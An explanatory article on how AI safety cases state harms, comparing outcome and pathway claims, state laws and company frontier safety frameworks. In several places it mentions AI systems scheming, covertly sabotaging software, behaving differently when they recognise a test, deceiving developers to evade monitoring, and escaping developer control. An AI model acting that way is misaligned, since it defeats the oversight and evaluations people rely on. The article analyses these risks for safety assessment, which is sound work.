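# Mechanistic and outcome-based statements of harm in AI safety cases

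## Safety cases and two ways of stating a harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways, aircraft makers and offshore oil companies have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, AI developers, governments and researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

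Every safety case contains claims about harm, and these claims take two main forms. A claim can specify how the harm would occur ("the model does not help a novice past this step of an attack") or only the result ("the model does not contribute to mass casualties"). The two forms require different evidence, even though they sound similar, and the first claim can be true while the second is false.

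### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal start to the country's nuclear industry in 1965. Earlier regulation set design rules for engineers to follow. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made developers think through the safety of a whole system. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside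 the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and illustrate them with a sketch for an imaginary AI model that anyone can use online.

- The objective fixes what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly probability of one in ten million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
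- The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, and records of expert consultation.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds: which model, with which safeguards, open to whom and for how long. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model; beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

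The objective of a safety case has to concern outcomes. Buhl and colleagues contrast it with claims about the product (its design follows a standard) and claims about the process (the testers used the best available techniques). The top-level claim in a full safety case is therefore about outcomes, but the material supporting it can vary. Buhl and colleagues accept that early AI safety cases may use a proxy instead, such as a limit on what the model can do, and they expect objectives to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

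Most early arguments have been inability arguments, in which the developer holds that the system is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require, even if it or its user tries. In 2024, AISI considered capability tests enough to address severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. This argument fails once models gain those abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. Developers of those systems would then have to argue that outside controls would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model would not cause harm even though it could.

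Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, that critics say they give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence for either view. Feakins and colleagues object that writers on frontier AI have mostly treated a safety case as a justification that the developer assembles at release, whereas safety engineers build one from the first design decisions until the system is retired.

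### Hazards, threat models and defeaters

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is written for people who draft safety standards. The example used here to explain the guide's main terms is a model that knows a good deal of microbiology.

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this case it would be deaths in an outbreak.
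- A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the model's working knowledge of how to grow a pathogen.
- A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm: somebody uses that knowledge to grow a pathogen and releases it.
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has put safeguards in place.

AI researchers more often speak of a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under what conditions. Feakins and colleagues treat "threat model" as the AI field's counterpart to "hazardous event". The match is loose, because a hazardous event is a single occurrence, while a threat model also covers the actor and the steps that lead to that occurrence.

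Guide 51 is less consistent about the word "safe". It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, without limiting where the risk comes from. A page later, it describes "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and rejects the popular idea that it means protected from all hazards. If a product causes harm in a way that nobody recognised beforehand, it could have been safe all along under the second definition but may never have been safe under the first. The claims that AI developers make differ in the same way.

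A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim. Evidence seldom proves a safety claim outright, so a defeater can override the reasons for believing it. Barrett and colleagues list eighteen defeaters in a draft case for a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their software. One casts doubt on a step in the reasoning, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and a good score may then not carry over to ordinary use. Another casts doubt on the claim that the firm has identified all residual risks, because long use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate this second defeater as high in severity and judge that neither more evidence nor better argument can remove it. They conclude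 that an unresolved defeater means the case needs more work at that point, not that the case fails.

### Outcome, pathway and capability claims

An outcome claim bounds a harmful result without saying how the result would come about. A pathway claim concerns harm that arrives by a named causal route. Here is one of each about the same model:

- Outcome claim: "The chance that the model contributes to an event that kills 1,000 or more people in the coming year is below 0.5%."
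- Pathway claim: "The chance that a person without laboratory training uses the model's advice to grow and release a pathogen, and thereby kills 1,000 or more people in the coming year, is below 0.5%."

Every event that counts under the pathway claim also counts under the outcome claim, so if the outcome claim is true, the pathway claim must be true as well. The pathway claim can be true while the outcome claim is false, because the model might contribute to a thousand deaths in other ways, such as through a trained virologist, an attack on a power grid or a fault in hospital software. The outcome claim is therefore stronger and harder to support.

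The pathway claim can be tested directly because it specifies an actor and a step. A tester can recruit people without laboratory training and measure how far they get with and without the model's help. Nobody can run a comparable test for the outcome claim. Nobody would choose to wait and see whether a thousand people die, and a year without such an event would be weak evidence for a figure of one in ten million. Support for an outcome claim has to be indirect, and it usually comes from an analysis that splits the outcome into routes. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, begins with a set of catastrophic outcomes and then maps the causal pathways that could produce them.

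An outcome claim about AI doesn't specify how the model leads to harm, but it still makes a causal claim. "Contributes to" means that the model made some difference, so an analyst has to compare what happens with the model to what would happen without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for each kind of attack by subtracting the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it.

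A capability claim describes one step toward a harm without stating the harm itself or its probability. For the same model, such a claim might be "The model cannot guide a person without laboratory training through growing a pathogen." Developers like these claims because a laboratory can check them before release, and many company thresholds take this form. Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and they note that a model could cross a capability-based threshold without crossing an outcome-based one.

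If a route to harm requires an ability that the model lacks, the model adds nothing by that route. Having the ability implies little about harm, because someone still has to want to use it, get past the safeguards and succeed at every other step. An inability argument therefore relies on what the model can't do. To support an outcome claim this way, a developer has to show that the model lacks certain abilities and that every route to the outcome needs at least one of them. Tests can support the first claim. The second is about all possible routes, and Buhl and colleagues insist that the safety case must argue for it. The developer has to explain why a system below the chosen capability limits is safe enough, as well as report that it is below them.

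### Two senses of "mechanism"

People often call pathway claims "mechanistic", which can be confusing because the word has two senses. The mechanism of a harm can mean the series of steps in the world by which an actor harms victims. It can also mean the computation inside the model that turns an input into an output. "Mechanistic interpretability", the study of that computation, takes its name from the second sense.

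*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and treats "causal" as a type of argument and "mechanistic" as a type of evidence. Causal arguments justify safety by identifying and mitigating the causes of failures or hazardous behaviour. Mechanistic evidence explains a model's behaviour by methods such as tracing the internal features that produce it. The review lists six studies that explicitly use mechanistic evidence and about forty that use tests of behaviour. Buhl and colleagues also use "mechanistic" to refer to a model's internals. They expect safety cases to need evidence from inside the model once models can adjust their behaviour to pass tests.

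Neither kind of mechanism requires the other. A trial with volunteers can support the claim about the untrained person and the pathogen without anyone looking inside the model. A finding about the model's internals can apply to many routes to harm. If researchers could show that a model never forms covert plans against its developers, they could assign a lower probability to every harm that depends on such a plan, including harms by routes nobody has thought to list.

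### Named pathways and the remainder

The relation between pathway claims and outcome claims can be written as a sum, which comes from a classic paper on nuclear risk, Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They treat risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst answers with a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. The scenarios are categories of events, and Kaplan and Garrick require them to be mutually exclusive.

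Kaplan and Garrick then take up an objection that critics had raised against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics worried about missing scenarios, since the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick grant the point and add a category called "other", which by definition holds every scenario not listed elsewhere. This makes the list logically complete, and the objection becomes a question of what probability to assign to "other".

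For a single outcome, such as an event that kills at least 1,000 people within a year, this gives

P(outcome) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + r

where each p is the probability that the outcome arrives by one of the named pathways, and r is the remainder, the part of the risk that comes by routes the safety case does not name. The sum is exact if the analyst counts the first such event in the year and assigns it to exactly one route. The remainder differs from Guide 51's residual risk. Residual risk is whatever survives the safeguards, on named and unnamed routes alike. The remainder exists before any safeguard does, and it includes routes that somebody knows about but left out as well as routes that nobody has imagined.

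The same addition works for expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its size, summed over events. Anterola and colleagues add up expected harm across the pathways in their model but include no term for harm from outside it, which in effect sets that harm to zero. Kaplan and Garrick also had a reservation about multiplying probability by size, because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score. Fixing one outcome in advance and adding up only probabilities avoids that problem.

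In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues start with the outcome claim that the coding agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. "Unacceptable" covers any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. They allot half of that probability to harm that involves human malice and half to harm without it. They then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming (the agent's covert pursuit of aims that the firm did not intend), which gives each 1 in 40,000. To make these allowances add up, they require each split to assign every harm scenario to exactly one branch, and a scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause. They record as a defeater that they have not yet tried this rule on hybrid routes.

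Some of these splits are more clearly exhaustive than others. "With malice" and "without malice" cover every case by definition, but "scheming" and "mistake" do so only if "mistake" includes everything that is neither malicious nor covert. Further down, the draft assigns scheming's entire allocation of 1 in 40,000 to sabotage through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm that the agent does directly on the firm's own systems. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet set those allocations, but the omission would be hard to spot in a case without numbers.

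Routes that cause no harm themselves add another complication. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes precursor pathways, in which a model degrades the defences that would otherwise stop something worse. A precursor should not get its own term in the sum, because the harm occurs through some other route. It instead makes those other routes more probable, including unnamed ones.

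Because a named pathway succeeds only if every step succeeds, an analyst can calculate its probability by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps, each one assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance in a given year that an untrained person tries to make a pathogen with the model's help, a 20% chance that someone who tries manages to grow it, and a 10% chance that someone who grows it releases it and kills 1,000 people. The pathway's probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. A safeguard that cuts any one of these figures to a tenth also cuts the pathway's probability to a tenth, provided the later figures stay the same. The later figures may rise, however, because the people who get past a safeguard are likely to be more skilled than those it stops, and so more likely to complete the remaining steps.

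An extended version of the example adds two more named pathways and a remainder, again with invented numbers. The developer then installs safeguards that cut the risk from each of the three named pathways tenfold.

| Route to the outcome | Yearly probability before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained person makes and releases a pathogen | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Criminal group attacks a power grid | 0.1% | 0.01% |
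| Model covertly sabotages safety-critical software | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Remainder | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Total | 0.65% | 0.335% |

The developer has cut the risk from the named pathways by nine-tenths, from 0.35% to 0.035%, but the outcome's probability has only about halved, from 0.65% to 0.335%. The remainder made up 46% of the total before the safeguards and makes up 90% after them. Another tenfold cut to the named pathways would lower the total to 0.3035%, a reduction of about 0.03 percentage points, and even perfect safeguards on those pathways could not bring it below 0.3%. The table simplifies by holding the remainder fixed. Safeguards that act on many routes would lower it, and attackers who switch from a blocked route to an unlisted one would raise it.

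The result then depends on the size of r, and the 0.3% in the table is only an assumption. Kaplan and Garrick propose estimating the "other" category like any other, with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. No unlisted scenario has happened yet, or it would be on the list. That fact is always available as evidence. It had some weight for reactors, because many similar plants had been running for years, but it has much less for a young technology. If an analyst starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n years without an event the estimate for the next year is 1/(n + 2). That is about 17% after four years, and it would take some 330 years to reach 0.3%. Few analysts would start from such ignorance, but the calculation shows that confidence in a small r rests almost entirely on what the analyst already believed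 about how such harms arise.

The analyst does not always need a precise figure. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, call a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to settle whether the system is safe. In the example, if the tolerable limit were 0.5% a year, the analyst would only need to show that the remainder is below 0.465%. If the limit were 0.1%, the remainder would have to be below 0.065%, and a system with the risks in the table would fail however well the developer guarded the three named pathways.

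Even if a developer could prove that the named pathways together carry no more than 0.035% a year, the probability of the outcome would be at most 0.035% plus the remainder r, and the proof would put no limit on r. To bound the probability of the outcome, the developer needs a separate claim about the remainder, with its own argument and evidence. The developer could claim that the remainder is below 0.4%, which is much weaker than claiming that there is no remainder. The RobotCorp draft makes the stronger claim, that the firm has identified all residual risks, and Barrett and colleagues believe no evidence can remove the defeater for that claim.

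## Harm thresholds that name only an outcome

A limit on an outcome applies to every route to that outcome, including routes nobody has named. Lawmakers and AI companies still tend to add routes or abilities to their limits. California and New York define a catastrophe by its size, but they also require that a model cause it in one of several listed ways. Among three leading companies, only Google DeepMind words its threshold for cyberattacks as an outcome.

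### The definitions in California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the official code page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. Anterola and colleagues describe both laws by their figures: a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The full definition is narrower. Its wording is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI legislation, and in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

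- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Both definitions therefore combine an outcome, which sets the size of the harm, with a closed list of the routes by which it can occur. They cover a trained virologist who kills 1,000 people with expert-level help from a model, but not a fault in model-written hospital software that kills as many. Whether they cover a model's attack on a power grid depends on who runs it. The attack counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but seems not to count if a criminal group directs the model at each step, because the second item on the list requires that such oversight be absent.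 A court might decide that the group's supervision was not "meaningful", but the wording leaves it unclear whether the definitions cover the most familiar kind of cyber misuse.

Other parts of the definition narrow the outcome. The $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each would not meet it, even though they total $10 billion. New York's legislature also specified that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", a standard that sets no probability and excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen. Guide 51 similarly describes "safe" as protected from recognised hazards.

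New York has already changed its figures once. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier text that set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature then repealed that text and adopted California's definition.

Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", including one kind that involves no injury but is a step on the way to harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

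Both laws define a catastrophic risk by an outcome and three routes to it, but neither tells a company how to measure one. Large developers must publish a framework that sets thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, and they choose those capabilities themselves. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

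### Cyber thresholds at three companies

The companies' own definitions of the worst harms set a much higher threshold than the laws do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms. In a footnote to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

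For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues collected the thresholds in the three companies' policies.

| Company and policy | What crosses the line | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Capability |
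| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | None |

Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which adds "tracked" levels that trigger precautions at lower abilities, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, names those levels and a stricter security standard as the two main changes, so the cyber threshold appears unchanged. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber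 risk more like an outcome, as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. It uses "such as" to introduce routes to harm as examples, whereas the state laws' lists are closed.

In version 2.2, Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, though Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests for cyber ability. The four risk categories in the February 2026 Risk Report do not include cyber. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covers autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

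A model can cross OpenAI's High threshold or Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing the other, although Anterola and colleagues think the two describe roughly the same harm. Suppose that "severe scale" in Google DeepMind's threshold means $10 billion a year in added expected harm, a figure invented for this example. Model A can attack ordinary companies from start to finish, and criminals use it for 2,000 extra successful attacks a year at $1 million each. It crosses OpenAI's threshold but adds only $2 billion in harm, too little to cross Google DeepMind's. Model B can't complete an attack or find useful flaws by itself, but it is an excellent adviser to skilled attackers. It raises the yearly chance of a $500 billion attack on a power grid from 1% to 4%, which adds $15 billion in expected harm. Model B crosses Google DeepMind's threshold, but whether it crosses OpenAI's is debatable.

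The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the possibility of something like Model B. It calls the High threshold vague and warns that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's phrase "including by automating" may cover such a model, but it doesn't specify an ability that a tester could look for.

The difference between companies is larger at the next level up. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the company halts further development until it has specified adequate ones. Anterola and colleagues find no equivalent threshold at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The same test results could therefore stop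 development at one company and trigger no cyber commitment at another.

Thresholds that describe capabilities can also become outdated. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders patch old ones. A target that was "reasonably hardened" in 2025 may be easy to attack two years later, so a model could cross the threshold without improving. A threshold stated in deaths or dollars keeps its meaning, although the abilities needed to reach it change.

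### What an outcome limit offers

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the fullest case for stating limits as outcomes. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability threshold as a limit on what a model can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled because they limit what society wants to avoid. A company that fixes its limit in advance is also less able to rationalize whatever risk its latest model poses. It can spend its safety budget where the money reduces the most risk, and it avoids committing early to a safeguard that may prove wrong.

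A threshold that names only an outcome applies however the harm is caused. If attackers abandon phishing for a technique nobody has thought of, a limit on damage still applies, but a limit on the model's skill at phishing becomes irrelevant.

Thresholds that share a unit can also be compared across companies and even industries. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A threshold that refers to "reasonably hardened targets" cannot be compared with these standards.

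However, a harm estimate can be compared directly with a legal threshold only if both measure the same thing. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They warn that this figure includes defence spending and covers a full year of losses, while SB 53 counts property damage from one incident. They use the estimate as a rough reference point and do not equate it with the legal figure.

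Companies also have to agree on what to compare a model with. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across companies. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by judging both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

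Koessler and colleagues don't recommend that companies base decisions mainly on risk thresholds yet. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They propose three steps:

1. The company sets a risk threshold.
2. It models the pathways from a system's abilities to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold.
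3. It makes that level its capability threshold and relies mainly on capability tests.

The outcome justifies the capability threshold, but the second step reintroduces the pathways. Even the opening example of a risk threshold specifies an actor, since it limits how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Google DeepMind similarly derives its critical capability levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, using the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable. This inability argument covers only the foreseeable paths, although the company says it continues to look for other risk domains.

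### How many years without a catastrophe would be enough

Without a pathway model, the remaining evidence for an outcome claim is the record of what has happened. For rare events, that record would have to be extremely long. Suppose that each system-year, meaning one AI system in use for one year, is an independent trial with the same probability p of a catastrophe. The chance of n system-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

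(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer needs about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. Twenty comparable systems would take 1,500 years to accumulate that many. The limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch would require 30 million system-years.

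Counting in smaller units, such as user-years, does not help. A system with a million users accumulates a million user-years every year, but to keep the system's yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk from each user has to be below 1 in 10 billion. Showing that takes 30 billion user-years, which a million users would take 30,000 years to accumulate.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that the rate is constant, and both assumptions favor the developer. Copies of a model share weaknesses, so a trick that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably defeat them on all, and a thousand copies provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. The rate changes because attackers learn and developers replace their models within months, so a clean record for last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

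A catastrophe would count heavily against the claim, but by then the people the threshold was meant to protect would already have been harmed. Investigators would still have to establish that the model materially contributed.

Testing a single step is far more practical. A tester can have a model attempt one stage of an attack 60 times in a few days, and if the model fails every time, the same formula puts its success rate on that test below about 5%. This result supports a capability claim under test conditions, but not yet an outcome claim.

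### "Severe", "acceptable" and "very low"

If a harm threshold has no number, data cannot settle whether a model stays below it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. In such cases the company in effect defines acceptable risk by the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders find it hard to check whether those safeguards are enough.

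OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more specific about size, giving orders of magnitude for deaths and monetary damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two reviewers with the same evidence could disagree about whether a 0.1% yearly chance of such harm meets that standard. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rates its four risks on a verbal scale, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

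Vague terms matter more now that companies face fines for breaking their own frameworks. SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. A promise to keep severe risk acceptable is very hard to break if the company defines neither "severe" nor "acceptable".

### Automated AI research

Companies also set thresholds for models that could do AI research themselves, an ability that is neither a harm in itself nor a step on only one route to harm. They are concerned that such models would speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind describes the ability as a cross-cutting risk factor that could feed several pathways, including misuse and misalignment. Anthropic lists three worries: a country or group could gain a lasting lead in power, models with dangerous goals could cause harm while they run the research, and rapid progress could bring many other risks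 at once. Its Risk Report gives no probability for any of them and says that its authors have no consensus on the likelihood.

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for cyber risk and attempt to do so for biological risk, but they model no harm pathways for automated research. Their threshold depends on the rate of AI progress. Applying it involves measuring progress, establishing the baseline trend, and checking whether a model breaks that trend. They believe the threshold already covers the language that all three companies use.

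OpenAI uses a similar trigger. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, for which a fifth of the time would be about four weeks.

A rate of progress is much easier to observe than a catastrophe, and limiting it would reduce the risk from every route that depends on faster research. But the measurement comes late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would have made fifteen months' worth of progress before the trigger took effect. The trend also doesn't show where to set the limit. OpenAI justifies having a limit by saying that its oversight could no longer keep up with new risks,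 but its framework includes no calculation to support choosing five times the 2024 pace rather than three or ten.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report applies this kind of reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6. The company argued that the model was not close to fully automating research in key fields, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for the others. Its tests were no longer much help. Anthropic would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

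METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and published its findings in May 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion. Its main objections to the survey are these:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
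- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level, and the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thinks this wording could have encouraged low estimates.
- Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thinks such follow-ups can bias responses.
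- METR's own trials with software developers made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

METR also considered 16 responses a small sample. In the executive summary of its original review, METR added that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR dropped that objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Anthropic gave no reason to believe that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it. Another objection is that full automation may be the wrong cut-off, because progress could still accelerate enormously if models ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

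METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the Risk Report. Its own evaluations supported the conclusion, and after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but redacted nothing.

METR does not object that Anthropic failed to trace a path from faster research to catastrophe. Its complaints about the survey would apply to any claim about what the model can do, including one within a detailed pathway. Its objection to the proxy is about coverage of other fields. Its point about partial automation comes closest, but it identifies a route to rapid progress that Anthropic's cut-off misses, not one from rapid progress to catastrophe. METR does not question the assumption that rapid progress would be dangerous. Its review is therefore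 good evidence against this survey and this cut-off, but little evidence on whether a threshold needs a harm pathway.

The missing pathway still leaves a gap in Anthropic's conclusion. The risk by this route is the chance that the model automates research multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If the second figure were 10%, a 1% chance of automation would mean a risk of 0.1%, while a 40% chance would mean 4%. An employee would have given the same survey answer whether they believed the chance of automation was 1% or 40%. Full automation is harder than replacing one junior researcher, so its probability should be lower than the survey figure, but nobody has estimated how much lower. METR expressed a similar doubt in its ratings. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the first claim was enough to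 establish that the risk was low.

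## Whether a risk needs a nameable pathway to count

Before a company can set a threshold for a risk, it has to decide which risks to consider. It can choose to consider a risk only if someone can describe a causal route to it. This rule keeps developers from spending effort on speculative risks, but it can also exclude real dangers that are hard to describe in advance.

### Two versions of the rule

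Meta (2025) adopted the rule in its first Frontier AI Framework, which covers a risk only if it meets four criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway to the outcome, and define at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: existing tools can't produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that actor.
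- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

An account of how the harm would happen satisfies the first criterion only if testers can also simulate part of it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, describes, for example, a model that directs swarms of commercial drones to kill people. Meta classes this risk as "emerging" and sets no threshold for it because the tests are too immature.

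The 2026 version keeps all four criteria, but "net new" now means new compared with a world without general-purpose AI. The earlier wording compared outcomes only with existing tools, so an outcome could have stopped counting as new once a competitor's model made it possible. A model now needs safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas the main standard used to be whether it would "uniquely enable" one. However, development can now continue at the Critical level with sufficient safeguards, where previously it stopped. Meta is also more open about the limits of its approach, saying that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that it handles some serious harms, such as those that unfold gradually, through other safety processes.

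The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four similar features, including "a credible pathway to extreme harm". Its test is looser, because it describes safety frameworks as "especially valuable" for risks with these features and accepts that an unlikely risk can still be credible. The Forum says developers should allow for realistic advances in capability without "becoming overly speculative", but it doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. The taxonomy also includes autonomous behaviour by AI systems, even though the Forum considers those risks entirely novel and without established methods of assessment.

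### The case for requiring a route

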